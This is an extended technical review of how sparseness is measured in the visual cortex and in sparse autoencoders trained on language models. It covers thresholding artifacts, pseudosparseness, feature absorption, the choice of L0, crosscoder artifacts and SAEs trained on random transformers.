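| Step applied to Gaussian noise | Share of non-zero outputs | Reduced kurtosis | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (S computed on magnitudes) | 100% | 0 | 0.36 |
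| Set negative values to zero | 50% | 2.4 | 0.68 |
| Subtract one standard deviation, then set negative values to zero | 16% | 19.9 | 0.91 |
| Add the squares of two independent values | 100% | 6 | 0.50 |

Setting a threshold one standard deviation above the mean raises the sparseness measure S most of the way to its maximum. In 2005, Lehky, Sejnowski and Desimone raised the possibility that high sparseness in complex cells is a side effect of nonlinear steps that lose information, and is unrelated to efficient coding.

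A unit with a high threshold really is silent most of the time, and anything that reads its output receives a mostly silent signal. But this doesn't show that the unit has detected a sparse cause in the world, or that the population has reduced its activity without losing information. The same caution applies to the many artificial networks and sparse autoencoders that set negative values to zero. One check is to pass noise with the same means and correlations as the real inputs through the same thresholding step and compare the sparsity scores.

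### The same cells for every stimulus

A population sparseness score cannot detect pseudosparseness. Lehky and colleagues demonstrated this by simulating the responses of 100 cells to 10,000 stimuli in two ways. In both, the responses to each stimulus followed the same skewed distribution, with many low values and a few high ones. In one simulation, they reassigned these values among the cells for each stimulus. In the other, each cell kept the same value for every stimulus. The reduced kurtosis was 1.705 in both cases, although the cells in the second simulation transmitted no information about the stimulus.

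To tell the two apart, Lehky and colleagues calculated the correlation across cells between the population's responses to each pair of stimuli, then averaged over all pairs. This pseudosparseness index was 0 for the first simulation and 1 for the second. In 12 sets of recordings from seven areas of the macaque cortex, it ranged from 0.59 to 0.98.

Lehky and colleagues suspect that V1 cells have different baseline firing rates, which could make their responses look sparse. One set of 66 recorded cells scored 0.782 on the index for striped patterns and 0.778 for natural images. The cells' average responses to the two kinds of stimulus had a correlation of 0.987, so a cell that fired a lot to stripes also fired a lot to natural images. In a model with overlapping tuning curves, giving all the cells the same baseline cut the index from 0.737 to 0.328, and using a wider variety of stimuli lowered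 it further.

How damaging is an index of 0.78? Suppose that each response is the sum of a fixed part, which differs between cells, and an independent part that changes with the stimulus. The correlation between two population responses is then

(variance of the fixed part) / (variance of the fixed part + variance of the changing part)

An index of 0.78 would mean that 78% of the variance between cells does not depend on the stimulus. Any sparseness score for the raw responses would mostly measure that fixed part. The other 22% could still reflect either a sparse or a dense code, and the index does not distinguish between them.

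Subtracting each cell's mean response and scoring the remainder would address that. Lehky and colleagues correctly warn that such normalisation drives their index artificially close to zero, because it removes what the index measures. Their objection matters when measuring how alike the raw responses are, but much less when testing whether the part that varies with the stimulus is sparse.

The four highest values, all above 0.9, may be inflated because they came from experiments with only eight shapes or positions, and the model predicts a higher index for a narrow set of stimuli. Recordings with more than a hundred stimuli gave values from 0.59 to 0.81. The benchmark of zero is also strict, because it requires every cell to have the same average response. A sparse code in which some cells stood for common things and others for rare things would not meet it.

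Calcium imaging of monkey V1 rules out complete pseudosparseness. The decoder that Tang and colleagues trained on the strongest responses performed better than chance, which would have been impossible if the same cells had responded equally to every image.

### Are the sparse directions better than random ones?

Heavy tails would be stronger evidence of a sparse code if they distinguished particular directions from others. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for such directions by choosing as many filters as the data have dimensions and making their outputs as statistically independent as possible. On natural images, this gives sparse outputs and small, oriented, edge-like filters similar to those Olshausen and Field found. In *Natural Image Coding in V1*, Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2009) asked how much these filters improve on others.

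They drew about 40,000 patches of 7 by 7 pixels from photographs of natural scenes and measured redundancy, the amount of information that the outputs share:

redundancy = (sum of the entropies of the single outputs) − (entropy of all the outputs together)

Entropy is the average number of bits needed to specify a value to a given precision. If the outputs are independent, the sum of their individual entropies equals their joint entropy, and the redundancy is zero.

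Any linear transform that removes correlations first whitens the data, rescaling them so that they vary equally in all directions, and then rotates them. Rescaling individual outputs afterwards doesn't affect redundancy. Different rotations give PCA, ICA or random filters. The comparison therefore isolates the choice of rotation, which changed L0 from 1 to 4 in the example with four units.

For colour images, whitening followed by a random rotation removed 4.07 bits of redundancy per output. ICA removed another 0.13 bits, or 3.2% of its total. For grey images, whitening and rotation removed 3.13 bits and ICA another 0.08, or 2.4% of its total. Larger patches did not increase ICA's advantage. Earlier researchers had reported gains of about 20% for grey images and over 100% for colour. Eichhorn and colleagues used the same colour data but could not reproduce these gains or find the source of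 the discrepancy.

ICA did worse than PCA on a second test, which measured how many bits a code needs for a given error in the reconstructed pixels. For the same error, PCA needed up to 1 bit less per output than the better of two versions of ICA. Storing an output in a limited number of bits requires rounding it, and rounding errors do less harm when the directions are perpendicular, as they are in PCA but not in ICA. When Eichhorn and colleagues applied PCA and ICA to whitened data without restoring the original scale, the two performed almost identically. So PCA did better because its directions suit an error measured in pixels, which makes the result weaker evidence about sparseness than it seems. Researchers face the same choice of error measure when they compare PCA with sparse autoencoders on language models.

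The most serious evidence against the sparse filters came from a spherical model, which has no filters. It assumes that the density of the whitened patches depends only on their distance from the origin, and it describes that distance with a curve that has two adjustable parameters, whereas the ICA model has more than 10,000. The spherical model predicted new colour patches better than ICA did, improving on random filters by 0.28 bits per output compared with 0.16 for ICA. For grey patches, the gains were 0.29 bits for the spherical model and 0.09 for ICA.

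Varying contrast explains why such a simple model does well. The higher a patch's contrast, the farther it lies from the origin. If contrast varies more than it would in a Gaussian cloud, the data have heavy tails along every direction but still look the same after any rotation. A search for sparse outputs will therefore find them along any direction, even though no direction is special.

Eichhorn and colleagues confirmed that the outputs of ICA are far from independent. They shuffled each output separately among the patches, which kept its distribution but broke its connection to the others, and then rotated the shuffled data at random. The result was close to a bell curve, as expected when many independent values are added together. The unshuffled data kept their heavy tails after the same rotation. The outputs must therefore rise and fall together, which shared contrast would cause.

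Natural images are still not Gaussian. Eichhorn and colleagues think that they contain a good deal of structure beyond correlations, and that linear edge filters capture little of it. Even a small share of the redundancy could matter a great deal to perception. To look for signs of this, they generated artificial patches from the models. Patches from the ICA model looked no more natural than those from random filters.

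### The case for sparse coding

As Eichhorn and colleagues acknowledge, ICA is a restricted version of sparse coding because it cannot have more directions than the patches have dimensions. An overcomplete dictionary has more directions than dimensions, so each patch can use the few that suit it best.

In *Training sparse natural image models with a fast Gibbs sampler* (2012), Theis, Sohl-Dickstein and Bethge tested whether the extra directions help, and let the data determine how sparse each weight should be. Their method could fit an ordinary bell curve, so it did not have to return a sparse answer, although it could not fit lighter tails. The weights it learned were extremely sparse, with most values near zero and an occasional large one. When they fixed a moderately sparse distribution in advance, the method made little use of the extra directions.

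The fit also improved. The scores for 8-by-8-pixel patches, in bits per pixel (higher is better), were as follows.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Single bell curve | 0.96 |
| Sparse model with as many directions as dimensions | 1.25 |
| Sparse model with twice as many directions | 1.36 |
| Sparse model with four times as many directions | 1.39 |
| Single cloud with varying contrast | 1.41 |
| Overcomplete filters whose outputs may depend on each other | 1.49 |

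Doubling the number of directions gave a clear gain, which answers part of the criticism of ICA. But a single cloud with varying contrast, a close relative of the spherical model, still scored slightly higher than the largest sparse dictionary. The two scored almost the same on patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The best model used many filters, as sparse coding does, but did not assume that their outputs are independent. Natural images probably have both edges that are seldom present and a local contrast that scales them all. Theis and colleagues suggest modelling groups of weights jointly for this reason.

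Another argument that sparse coding does not merely impose sparsity is that its results differ between kinds of data. In *On the Sparse Structure of Natural Sounds and Natural Images*, Dodds and DeWeese (2019) fitted the same kinds of model to photographs and to recorded speech. The features of the photographs all had similar distributions, with a sharp peak at zero and moderately heavy tails, whereas those of speech varied widely in how sparse they were. If these distributions were merely a product of the method, they should have been much the same for photographs and speech.

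For evidence from the brain, defenders of sparse coding rely mostly on experiments with natural stimuli, and the most useful of these change the stimulus while holding other things fixed. In Vinje and Gallant's experiment, wider films made cells more selective and made the responses of pairs of cells much less alike. Varying contrast can't easily explain either change, since the part of the film that drove each cell directly was the same. According to *Animation of natural scene by virtual eye-movements evokes high precision* (2013), the increase in sparseness also appears in cats, but there was no strong evidence of it in rodents at the time. *Latency shortening with enhanced sparseness and responsiveness in V1* (2022) reports a similar change with behaviour. Cells in V1 responded more strongly, and to fewer image patches, when the animal moved its eyes over a picture than when the picture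 first appeared.

Decorrelation between cells is compatible with the high pseudosparseness index. Vinje and Gallant compared two cells over many moments of a film, while Lehky and colleagues compared two stimuli over many cells. If all of one cell's responses double, its correlation with another cell stays the same, but the population's responses to different stimuli can become more alike.

A threshold is harder to rule out. The surrounding part of a wide film suppresses many cells, and if it reduced every response by the same amount, it would push the weaker ones below threshold and raise S, as in the table for Gaussian noise. Sparse coding predicts more specifically that cells compete, so that the cell that best explains part of an image suppresses its competitors. *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks* (2020) compared a network that had this kind of competition with two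 that lacked it, after training all three on a million image patches. All three learned edge-like filters, but the competing units were more selective for orientation. Some cells in monkey V1 are also more selective than the networks without competition could account for. This is evidence for competition in some cells, though selectivity varies widely among the monkey cells and some are unselective.

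Zhu, Stevenson and colleagues (2013), in *Sparse coding model captures V1 population response statistics to natural movies*, recorded a population of cells across the layers of cat V1 and compared the distribution of activity with a sparse coding model's predictions. As the title indicates, the model did well. Comparing distributions is a better test than using a single score, but other models could still produce the same distributions.

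### Should sparseness increase with experience?

Because there is no agreed threshold for calling a code sparse, Berkes, White and Fiser looked at how sparseness changes (*No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex*, 2009). They reasoned that if the cortex optimises its code for sparseness, the code should become sparser as a young animal gains visual experience, and less sparse under anaesthesia, which disrupts the connections through which cortical cells could compete. A sparse coding model trained on natural images showed both changes.

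The animals showed the opposite. In 15 ferrets that watched film scenes, at ages from eye opening to adulthood, population and lifetime sparseness both fell with age. In three adult rats, both rose as anaesthesia deepened. Berkes and colleagues concluded that the high sparseness in earlier recordings was probably a side effect of selective cells, or of the anaesthesia used in most of those experiments.

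Zylberberg and DeWeese answered the ferret result with simulations. They used SAILnet, a model from *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons* (2011) in which simulated cells inhibit each other and adjust their thresholds to keep a target firing rate. When thresholds and inhibition started high, the untrained network was sparser than its target, and its sparseness fell as it learned edge-like filters from natural images. When they started low, sparseness rose. Both networks ended up with similar filters and sparseness. Olshausen and Field's original program did the same when Zylberberg and DeWeese changed only the size of its random starting patterns. Small patterns need large weights to reproduce an image, and the penalty on large weights turns many of the weights off.

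Given the reply, the ferret result no longer counts as a refutation. An increase in sparseness during development would also have been weak support, since sparseness in a sparse coding model can rise or fall. Starting conditions cannot explain the rat result, because those animals were adults. However, anaesthesia also lowered their overall firing rates. Weaker input to cells with fixed thresholds raises S without any change in the code, so the rat result does not settle the matter either.

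### From cortex to artificial networks

Spike sorting errors and insensitive indicators have no counterpart in an artificial network. Researchers can also run the network on millions of inputs and repeat an input without noise.

In other respects, the comparison between brains and language models is loose. Spikes use energy, which gives a brain a reason to use few of them, but the usual training of a language model does not penalise activity. V1 has many more cells than the optic nerve has fibres, so its cells could be the elements of an overcomplete code. Under the superposition hypothesis, a language model has more features than neurons, so the sparse units in an analysis are usually a sparse autoencoder's latents, not the model's own neurons. The cells in a brain are also physically separate and each sends its own spikes, whereas in some parts of an artificial network the axes could be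 rotated and the next set of weights could undo the rotation. Artificial networks allow stronger tests, because researchers can randomise their weights or train them on features chosen in advance.

Apart from recording errors, the errors in the following table come from the choice of inputs, basis or statistic, and would remain even if the measurements were exact.

| Source of error | Test | Does it carry over to artificial networks? |
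|---|---|---|
| The instrument misses quiet cells, merges cells or loses weak responses | Record the same stimuli with two methods | No, for neurons. A sparse autoencoder can still miss weak features |
| Contrast, or the overall size of the response, varies between inputs | Use noise with the same variation in size, or divide each response by its overall size | Yes, wherever activations differ in length from one input to another |
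| Units differ in the range of their responses | Divide each unit's responses by their standard deviation | Yes, for neurons and for latents |
| A nonlinear step discards information | Put matched Gaussian noise through the same step | Yes, for thresholds in the network and in the sparse autoencoder |
| The same units respond to every input | Correlate the responses to different inputs, then subtract each unit's mean and score again | Yes, and the test can cover every unit |
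| The inputs are too few or too alike | Repeat the measurement on a wider set | Yes, with texts in place of images |
| Tails are equally heavy in every direction | Compare with random rotations and with a spherical model on new data | Yes, especially where the axes have no special role |
| The error measure favours one method | Compare methods at equal cost under more than one measure of error | Yes, for example when reconstruction error and the effect on the model's output disagree |

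## How much of the sparsity in a model's features is set by the analyst?

An analyst who trains a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a language model decides, at least roughly, how many latents will be active at a time, whereas a neuroscientist cannot decide in advance how many cells will respond to a picture. Some SAE designs take the number as an input, and with others the analyst adjusts a penalty until the number comes out as intended. A finding that a model uses a few dozen features at once may therefore only reflect this choice. The choice also affects which directions the SAE learns, and so what the features appear to be.

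### Four ways to limit the count

Language models process text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and an SAE rebuilds each token's activation separately. The common designs differ in how they set most entries of u = W_enc z + b_enc to zero.

The L1 design sets negative values to zero, so that fᵢ = max(0, uᵢ), and adds the sum of the latents' values to the training objective:

‖z − ẑ‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

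For a single latent whose direction has length 1 and a feature of strength s along that direction, the best activation f minimises (s − f)² + λf. The solution is f = s − λ/2, or zero if s is below λ/2. Weak features disappear, and strong ones come out weaker than they are, an effect called shrinkage. The analyst sets λ rather than the number of active latents (L0), but the difference is small in practice. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark for SAEs on synthetic data, adjusts λ during training until L0 reaches a target.

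TopK has no penalty. It keeps the k largest values, a rule that *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) applies after setting negative values to zero:

fᵢ = max(0, uᵢ) if this is among the k largest, and 0 otherwise

With k = 32, at most 32 latents are active on any token, whether the activations come from a trained model or a random number generator. In a dictionary of 32,768 latents, the average latent can therefore be active on at most 32/32,768 of the tokens, or about 0.1%.

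BatchTopK, which *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) introduced, applies the limit to a batch of B tokens together:

fᵢ = max(0, uᵢ) if this is among the B × k largest in the whole batch, and 0 otherwise

One token may get 5 latents and another 100, as long as the average is k. After training, a single threshold for all latents replaces the selection within a batch. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, this stops the result for one token from depending on the rest of the batch.

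JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold θᵢ and penalises the number of active latents, written ‖f‖₀:

fᵢ = uᵢ if uᵢ > θᵢ, and 0 otherwise

‖z − ẑ‖² + λ‖f‖₀

The software that turned calcium traces into events in the mouse recordings used the same kind of penalty. *Jumping Ahead* (2024) chose it for SAEs to avoid the drawbacks of L1, since a count does not depend on how strong an active latent is. But a count changes in jumps, so it has no slope that the training algorithm can use, and the method uses an approximate slope close to each threshold instead. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, uses this design. The number of active latents can still miss the analyst's target. In *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), JumpReLU SAEs with a target of 256 active latents had 122 and 203 when the experimenters added heavy noise before the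 threshold step.

### What the setting leaves open

The error at a given k is not a setting. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) trained TopK SAEs on activations from OpenAI's GPT-4 and fitted their mean squared error with a formula in k and the number of latents n:

error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

For a dictionary of about a million latents, the formula gives an error of 0.47 at k = 8, 0.36 at k = 32 and 0.28 at k = 128. Each fourfold increase in k reduces the error by a little under a quarter. If the model had a definite number of active features, the error should level off as k nears that number, but in the formula it keeps falling. However, the formula covers only small values of k, because reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches the number of neurons.

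Extra latents reduce the error even on a Gaussian cloud, but how fast the error falls compared with other data or other methods can be informative.

The analyst also doesn't set how activity is spread around the average. Some latents may be active on a large share of tokens and others never, and BatchTopK may give some tokens many more latents than others. *Priors in Time* (2025) shows that BatchTopK implicitly treats the latents active on one token as independent of those active on the next, and every set of the same size as equally likely. Real text violates the independence assumption, since a passage in French usually stays French for many tokens. If an SAE still finds a latent that stays active throughout the passage, the persistence must come from the activations, because the constraint does nothing to encourage it.

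### A feature without a latent of its own

Limiting the number of active latents can also change what the latents mean. Suppose a model has two features, A and B, with perpendicular unit directions a and b. B occurs only with A, so every activation is either a or a + b. The dictionary has two latents, and only one may be active per input.

| Latents in the dictionary | Squared error on a | Squared error on a + b |
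|---|---|---|
| "A" and "B" | 0 | 1 |
| "A" and "A with B" | 0 | 0 |

The "A with B" latent points along a + b and reproduces that input exactly, so training to minimise error favours the second dictionary, in which B has no latent of its own. The "A" latent is also misleading because it is inactive whenever B is present. The SAE activates only one latent per input, although some inputs contain two features.

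If two latents could be active, the correct dictionary would also be exact, so both dictionaries would have zero error. An L1 penalty would still be lower with the wrong one. If all directions have length 1, the penalty for the input a + b is 1 + 1 = 2 with the correct dictionary and √2 ≈ 1.41 with the other.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call this feature absorption. A latent for something specific takes on the direction of a more general feature and activates in place of the general feature's own latent. They proved that, for a pair like A and B, the L1 penalty falls steadily as absorption increases, while the error stays at zero. Their proof allows the absorbing latent's direction to grow longer, which accounts for part of the decrease, but the calculation with fixed lengths shows that the penalty falls even without this.

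Absorption also occurred in an experiment on synthetic data with four features, one present on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with an L1 penalty recovered all four. When one of the rare features occurred only together with the common one, the common feature's latent was inactive on inputs containing both. That latent was therefore active on 20% of inputs instead of 25%, and the average input had 0.35 active latents but 0.40 active features. Reconstruction error was low, so it did not reveal this discrepancy.

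Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in language models by studying how SAE latents track a word's first letter. One latent in a Gemma Scope SAE with an L0 of 59 seemed to detect words that start with S. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector, was 0.81. But it was inactive on "short", where a latent for variants of that word was active instead. The second latent's direction was only about a fifth as similar as the first's to the "starts with S" direction found by a probe, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of the probe direction.

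Setting the "short" latent to zero had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the "starts with S" part of the latent's direction beforehand. So the model used the information that "short" starts with S, even though the "starts with S" latent was inactive.

Chanin and colleagues tested hundreds of SAEs and found absorption in every one, with higher rates in SAEs with lower L0 or more latents. Their measure probably underestimates absorption because it counts only cases where the main latent is completely silent and a single other latent clearly takes over. Absorption makes general features look rarer than they are, so part of a latent's lifetime sparseness can come from the sparsity constraint even when the feature it detects is real.

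### Is there a right number?

Absorption requires that one feature imply, or nearly imply, another. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, found that ordinary correlations also cause latents to mix features if L0 is too low. They built artificial activations from five perpendicular features, each present 40% of the time, so that two were active on average. One feature was positively correlated with the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. When they started another SAE at the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8, training moved it away from that solution. The latents for the other four features each picked up some of the correlated feature's direction. When the correlations were negative, these latents picked up some of the opposite direction.

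The problem was worse in a larger test with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. At an L0 of 11, the SAE learned the features exactly. At 5, every latent was a mixture of features. At 18, many latents were still correct, but others had become degenerate mixtures because there were more active latents than active features. An SAE whose L0 started at 20 and fell to 11 during training recovered the features, but one whose L0 started at 2 and rose to 11 still had many wrong latents at the end.

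An SAE with wrong features can also look better on the usual test. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso limited the correct dictionary to 5 active latents and measured a mean squared error of 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE with mixed latents. Researchers commonly compare SAEs by plotting error against L0 and preferring the lower curve, so here they would have rejected the correct dictionary.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also proved that the correct dictionary is not a local optimum when some inputs have more active features than the limit allows. The proof is for an SAE without the offsets b, and it implies positive mixing between any two features that sometimes occur together when there is room for only one. In their experiments, which used offsets, uncorrelated features did not mix and negatively correlated features mixed with the opposite sign. The proof explains why too low a limit distorts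 the latents, but it doesn't fully explain which features mix or with what sign.

For real models, where nobody knows the true features, they suggest measuring how much the dictionary's directions overlap:

c_dec = the average of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)| over all pairs of latents

The cosine is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 or −1 for parallel ones. If many latents contain a bit of the same feature, their directions overlap and c_dec rises. In the test with 50 features, c_dec was lowest at the true L0 of 11.

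They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b at many values of L0. In both models, c_dec rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. The SAEs also did best at an L0 near 200 on a set of more than 100 classification tasks in which a probe could use only a few latents. Most of the public SAEs they surveyed have an L0 below 100.

Correcting the L0 setting does not make the latents dense, since an L0 of 200 is still only 0.6% of the dictionary. The method gives a range for L0 more than an exact measurement. In one layer of Gemma, the lowest c_dec lay in a long, shallow stretch above 200, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the method mainly for ruling out clearly wrong values. They suspect that at an L0 of 750 the limit was too high for some latents and too low for others.

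The best number of active latents also depends on the size of the dictionary. With 25 latents for the 50 artificial features, c_dec was lowest when about 7.6 latents were active, which is the average number active among the 25 most common features. The figure of 200 is thus an estimate for dictionaries of a particular size, not a count of the features that Gemma or Llama uses. It also rests on the assumption that the true features are sparse and nearly perpendicular. If related features share part of their directions, the dictionary with the least overlap may not be the correct one.

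The best L0 also depends on the test. On the first-letter task, Chanin and colleagues found that single latents from Gemma Scope performed best with an L0 of 25 to 50 in the earlier layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones. SAEs with a lower L0 missed more cases, and those with a higher L0 gave more false alarms. These values are only loosely comparable with 200, because the SAEs were different and the probe could combine several latents on the broader set of tasks. Chanin and colleagues warn against inferring a single best L0 from their results, which varied from letter to letter.

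With JumpReLU, the data can determine the count more directly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied λ over a wide range on the data with 50 features, L0 stayed close to 11. A similar plateau in a language model would be good evidence that the count depends more on the model than on the analyst. So far they offer this behaviour only as a possible reason why JumpReLU outperformed BatchTopK on Gemma at high L0.

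### What each encoder can detect

Even with a suitable L0, an SAE can miss a feature whose shape does not suit its encoder. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) derives the region of activation space where a latent can be active under each encoder design. With L1 and JumpReLU, this region is everything on one side of a flat boundary, so a latent can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates it from the rest. TopK keeps only the k largest latent activations, and its regions are wedges that spread out from a point, which suits concepts that differ in direction. The fixed k is also suitable only if every concept needs the same number of latents.

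One test of the first assumption used clusters of points in a plane, with each cluster standing for a concept. Some lay close to the origin, where no straight line could separate them from all the others. The best latents of the L1 and JumpReLU SAEs had an F1 score of 1 for a cluster that a line could separate, but never exceeded 0.5 for one of the inner clusters, whatever the level of sparsity. The TopK SAE's regions were more flexible, but it also did poorly on the inner cluster.

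In a second experiment, Hindupur and colleagues made five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, with 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. The TopK SAE used the same number of latents for every cluster, and its error on a cluster fell below 20% of the variance only when k exceeded that cluster's dimension. With k = 32, it would use at most 32 latents even for the 126-dimensional cluster, and only the error would show that this description is incomplete. The L1 and JumpReLU SAEs used more latents for clusters with more dimensions, though the numbers did not match exactly.

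Hindupur and colleagues also built SpaDE, an encoder in which a latent's activity depends on how close the activation is to a learned point. It isolated both kinds of cluster in the plane, and at one setting the number of active latents nearly matched the dimension of each cluster in the larger space. SpaDE assumes that distance separates concepts and can split one concept into many special cases, so they do not present it as the best design in general.

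All these tests used concepts that exclude one another, such as noun and verb, whereas the superposition hypothesis is about features that add together. The tests covered artificial clusters, a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, and an image model, but no large language model. They show that the encoder can determine which concepts an SAE finds, but they don't measure how many features in a large language model have shapes that the usual encoders miss.

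### Same L0, different features

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025), changing the form of the sparsity constraint changed the conclusion while L0 stayed the same. A crosscoder is an SAE that reconstructs the activations of two models at once. Each latent has one value per token but two directions, one for each model. The paper compares Gemma 2 2B before and after chat training. If a latent's direction has almost no length in the base model, researchers usually infer that chat training created the feature.

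The L1 crosscoder penalises the lengths of both directions:

λ Σ fⱼ (‖dⱼ^base‖ + ‖dⱼ^chat‖)

This can produce false discoveries in two ways. The first is shrinkage. Suppose a feature has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model, and λ = 0.8. The penalty subtracts λ/2 = 0.4 from each, leaving 0.6 and 0. The feature looks exclusive to the chat model, although the base model has it too.

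The sparsity penalty also does not distinguish one shared latent from two separate ones. If a feature has strength 1 in both models, a shared latent adds 1 + 1 to the penalty, and separate latents for the chat and base models add 1 each, so the total is 2 either way. Minder and colleagues found such pairs of separate latents, with identical directions.

Their test for false discoveries finds the multiple of a supposedly chat-only latent that best fits the base model's activations, then does the same for the chat model. If the ratio of the base multiple to the chat multiple is near zero, the latent is specific to the chat model. They ran the test separately on the part of the activations that the crosscoder had reconstructed and the part it had missed, to distinguish the two kinds of error. Most of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents failed this test.

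The researchers then trained a BatchTopK crosscoder with the same L0 of 100. It does not penalise length, so it can keep a weak base direction, and a shared latent takes up one place in the budget instead of the two that separate latents would need. Most of its chat-only latents passed the test. Among the 3,176 latents that looked most chat-specific in each crosscoder, more of the BatchTopK latents were genuine at every threshold.

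They also tested whether the latents affected the model's behaviour. They added the chat version of selected latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the rest of the chat model, and measured how much this narrowed the gap between its predictions and those of the real chat model. For the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half of the 3,176 latents that looked most chat-specific closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens of a reply, and the other half closed 6%. For the L1 crosscoder, the same ranking did not identify which latents mattered. With all their latents included, however, both crosscoders closed 78% of the gap, so they captured the difference between the models about equally well but divided it differently among their latents.

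BatchTopK also has a built-in assumption. It rewards using one latent instead of two, which could merge features that are only correlated, as in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments with a low L0. Minder and colleagues studied only the middle layers of small models. Over full replies, the part of the activations that their crosscoders failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the crosscoders' latents did.

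## Do sparse autoencoders pass tests where the right answer is known?

Nobody has a list of the features that Gemma or Llama uses, so nobody can check whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on these models has found the right ones. Researchers have therefore built tests where they know at least part of the answer. Some randomise a language model's weights, which leaves no learned computation for an SAE to find. Others generate artificial activations from features they chose, and still others freeze part of an SAE at random values to see which of its scores fall. SAEs often do badly on these tests, though some of the results are weaker evidence against them than they first appear.

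### SAEs on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of the network:

- the ordinary trained model;
- a model with Gaussian noise in place of all its weights, with the same mean and variance as each original weight matrix;
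- a model randomised in the same way, except that it keeps the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input);
- the model at step 0, before any training;
- a control, which is the trained model with fresh noise in place of the embedding each time a token occurs.

In the control, the word "paper" gets a different vector every time it appears, so the activations carry no information about which words are in the text.

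The main experiments used TopK SAEs with 32 active latents, so L0 could not differ between the networks. The networks could still differ in how well 32 latents rebuilt their activations and how easily the latents could be described in words. To measure the second, Heap and colleagues had a language model write a description of each latent from examples. The model then saw passages with some tokens marked and used the description to judge whether the latent had been active on those tokens. A score of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means no errors.

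In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The random networks were also closer to the trained network than to the control in how well the SAEs reconstructed their activations. Heap and colleagues got similar results in the two model sizes where they tried training the SAEs on ten times as much text.

The latents themselves were different. In a random network, one latent was active on the word "trainers" in a text about tennis coaches, in another about medical simulators and in a third about running shoes. A description such as "the word 'trainers'" predicts this latent perfectly, but the latent shows nothing about how a network processes meaning. To measure the difference, Heap and colleagues took the passages that activated each latent most and computed the entropy

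H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

where pₜ is the share of the latent's total activity that falls on token t. A latent that is active on a single token has an entropy of zero, and one that is equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of log 8.

Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained model, but in the random networks it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. Some latents in the trained model had both high entropy and a good description score, so they were active on many different words for a reason the description captured. In the random networks, latents active on more kinds of token tended to have worse descriptions. As Heap and colleagues say, entropy is only a rough measure of how abstract a latent is, and the noise control also had high entropy. But entropy and the description score together distinguished networks that the description score alone could not.

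### Does the sparsity come from the text?

So an SAE can find sparse, describable latents in a network that has learned nothing. The sparsity may come from the text. Each position in a passage holds exactly one of the roughly 50,000 tokens in Pythia's vocabulary, so the input can be described with an L0 of 1. Even a random network tends to produce similar activations each time it processes the same token, so a large enough dictionary can give each common token its own latent.

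The random networks scored worse than the trained ones at the smallest model sizes, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. Dictionary size may also help explain this pattern. Heap and colleagues used 64 latents per neuron, which gives about 33,000 latents for the smallest model and 262,000 for the largest. Only the larger dictionary has enough latents for each token in the vocabulary to have its own.

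Heap and colleagues consider two ways in which sparse structure could end up in a random network's activations. The first is that the input already has this structure and the network preserves it. If an input is x = Dz, where z is a list of mostly zero weights and D a dictionary, then multiplying by a weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but the sparse weights are the same. A nonlinear step does not necessarily destroy this structure. In one experiment, three sparse features were packed into two dimensions and sent through a small random network. The output still had visible arms along separate directions, with fewer points between them than in the input.

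The second possibility is that random layers add sparse structure of their own. To test this, Heap and colleagues made artificial data from 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time, and a Gaussian control with the same mean and standard deviation. At the same explained variance, SAE codes were much sparser for the sparse data than for the Gaussian data. After both data sets had passed through a random two-layer network, SAEs could describe the Gaussian data almost as sparsely as the other. This may be partly because the network's hidden layer sets negative values to zero, which also raises the sparseness scores of plain Gaussian noise. Word vectors also became easier to describe sparsely after passing through a random network.

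Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in random transformers. Their noise control is some evidence for the first. If the layers created most of the sparse structure, the control's activations should become easier to reconstruct in later layers, but its reconstruction errors tended to rise while those of the other versions fell. This evidence is limited because the control had trained weights and each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total that still contains the original noise.

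The sparsity may come from the text itself, rather than from anything the network learned or from the SAE. The forum post *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features...* gives the example of a model that never saw Wikipedia in training. An SAE trained on that model's activations for text that includes Wikipedia would probably find a latent for Wikipedia's citation format, although nothing in the model's training would have led it to represent that format with its own direction. The post proposes mixing a few SAE features with made-up ones and testing whether anyone can tell which are which by using the model's weights, without looking at the data.

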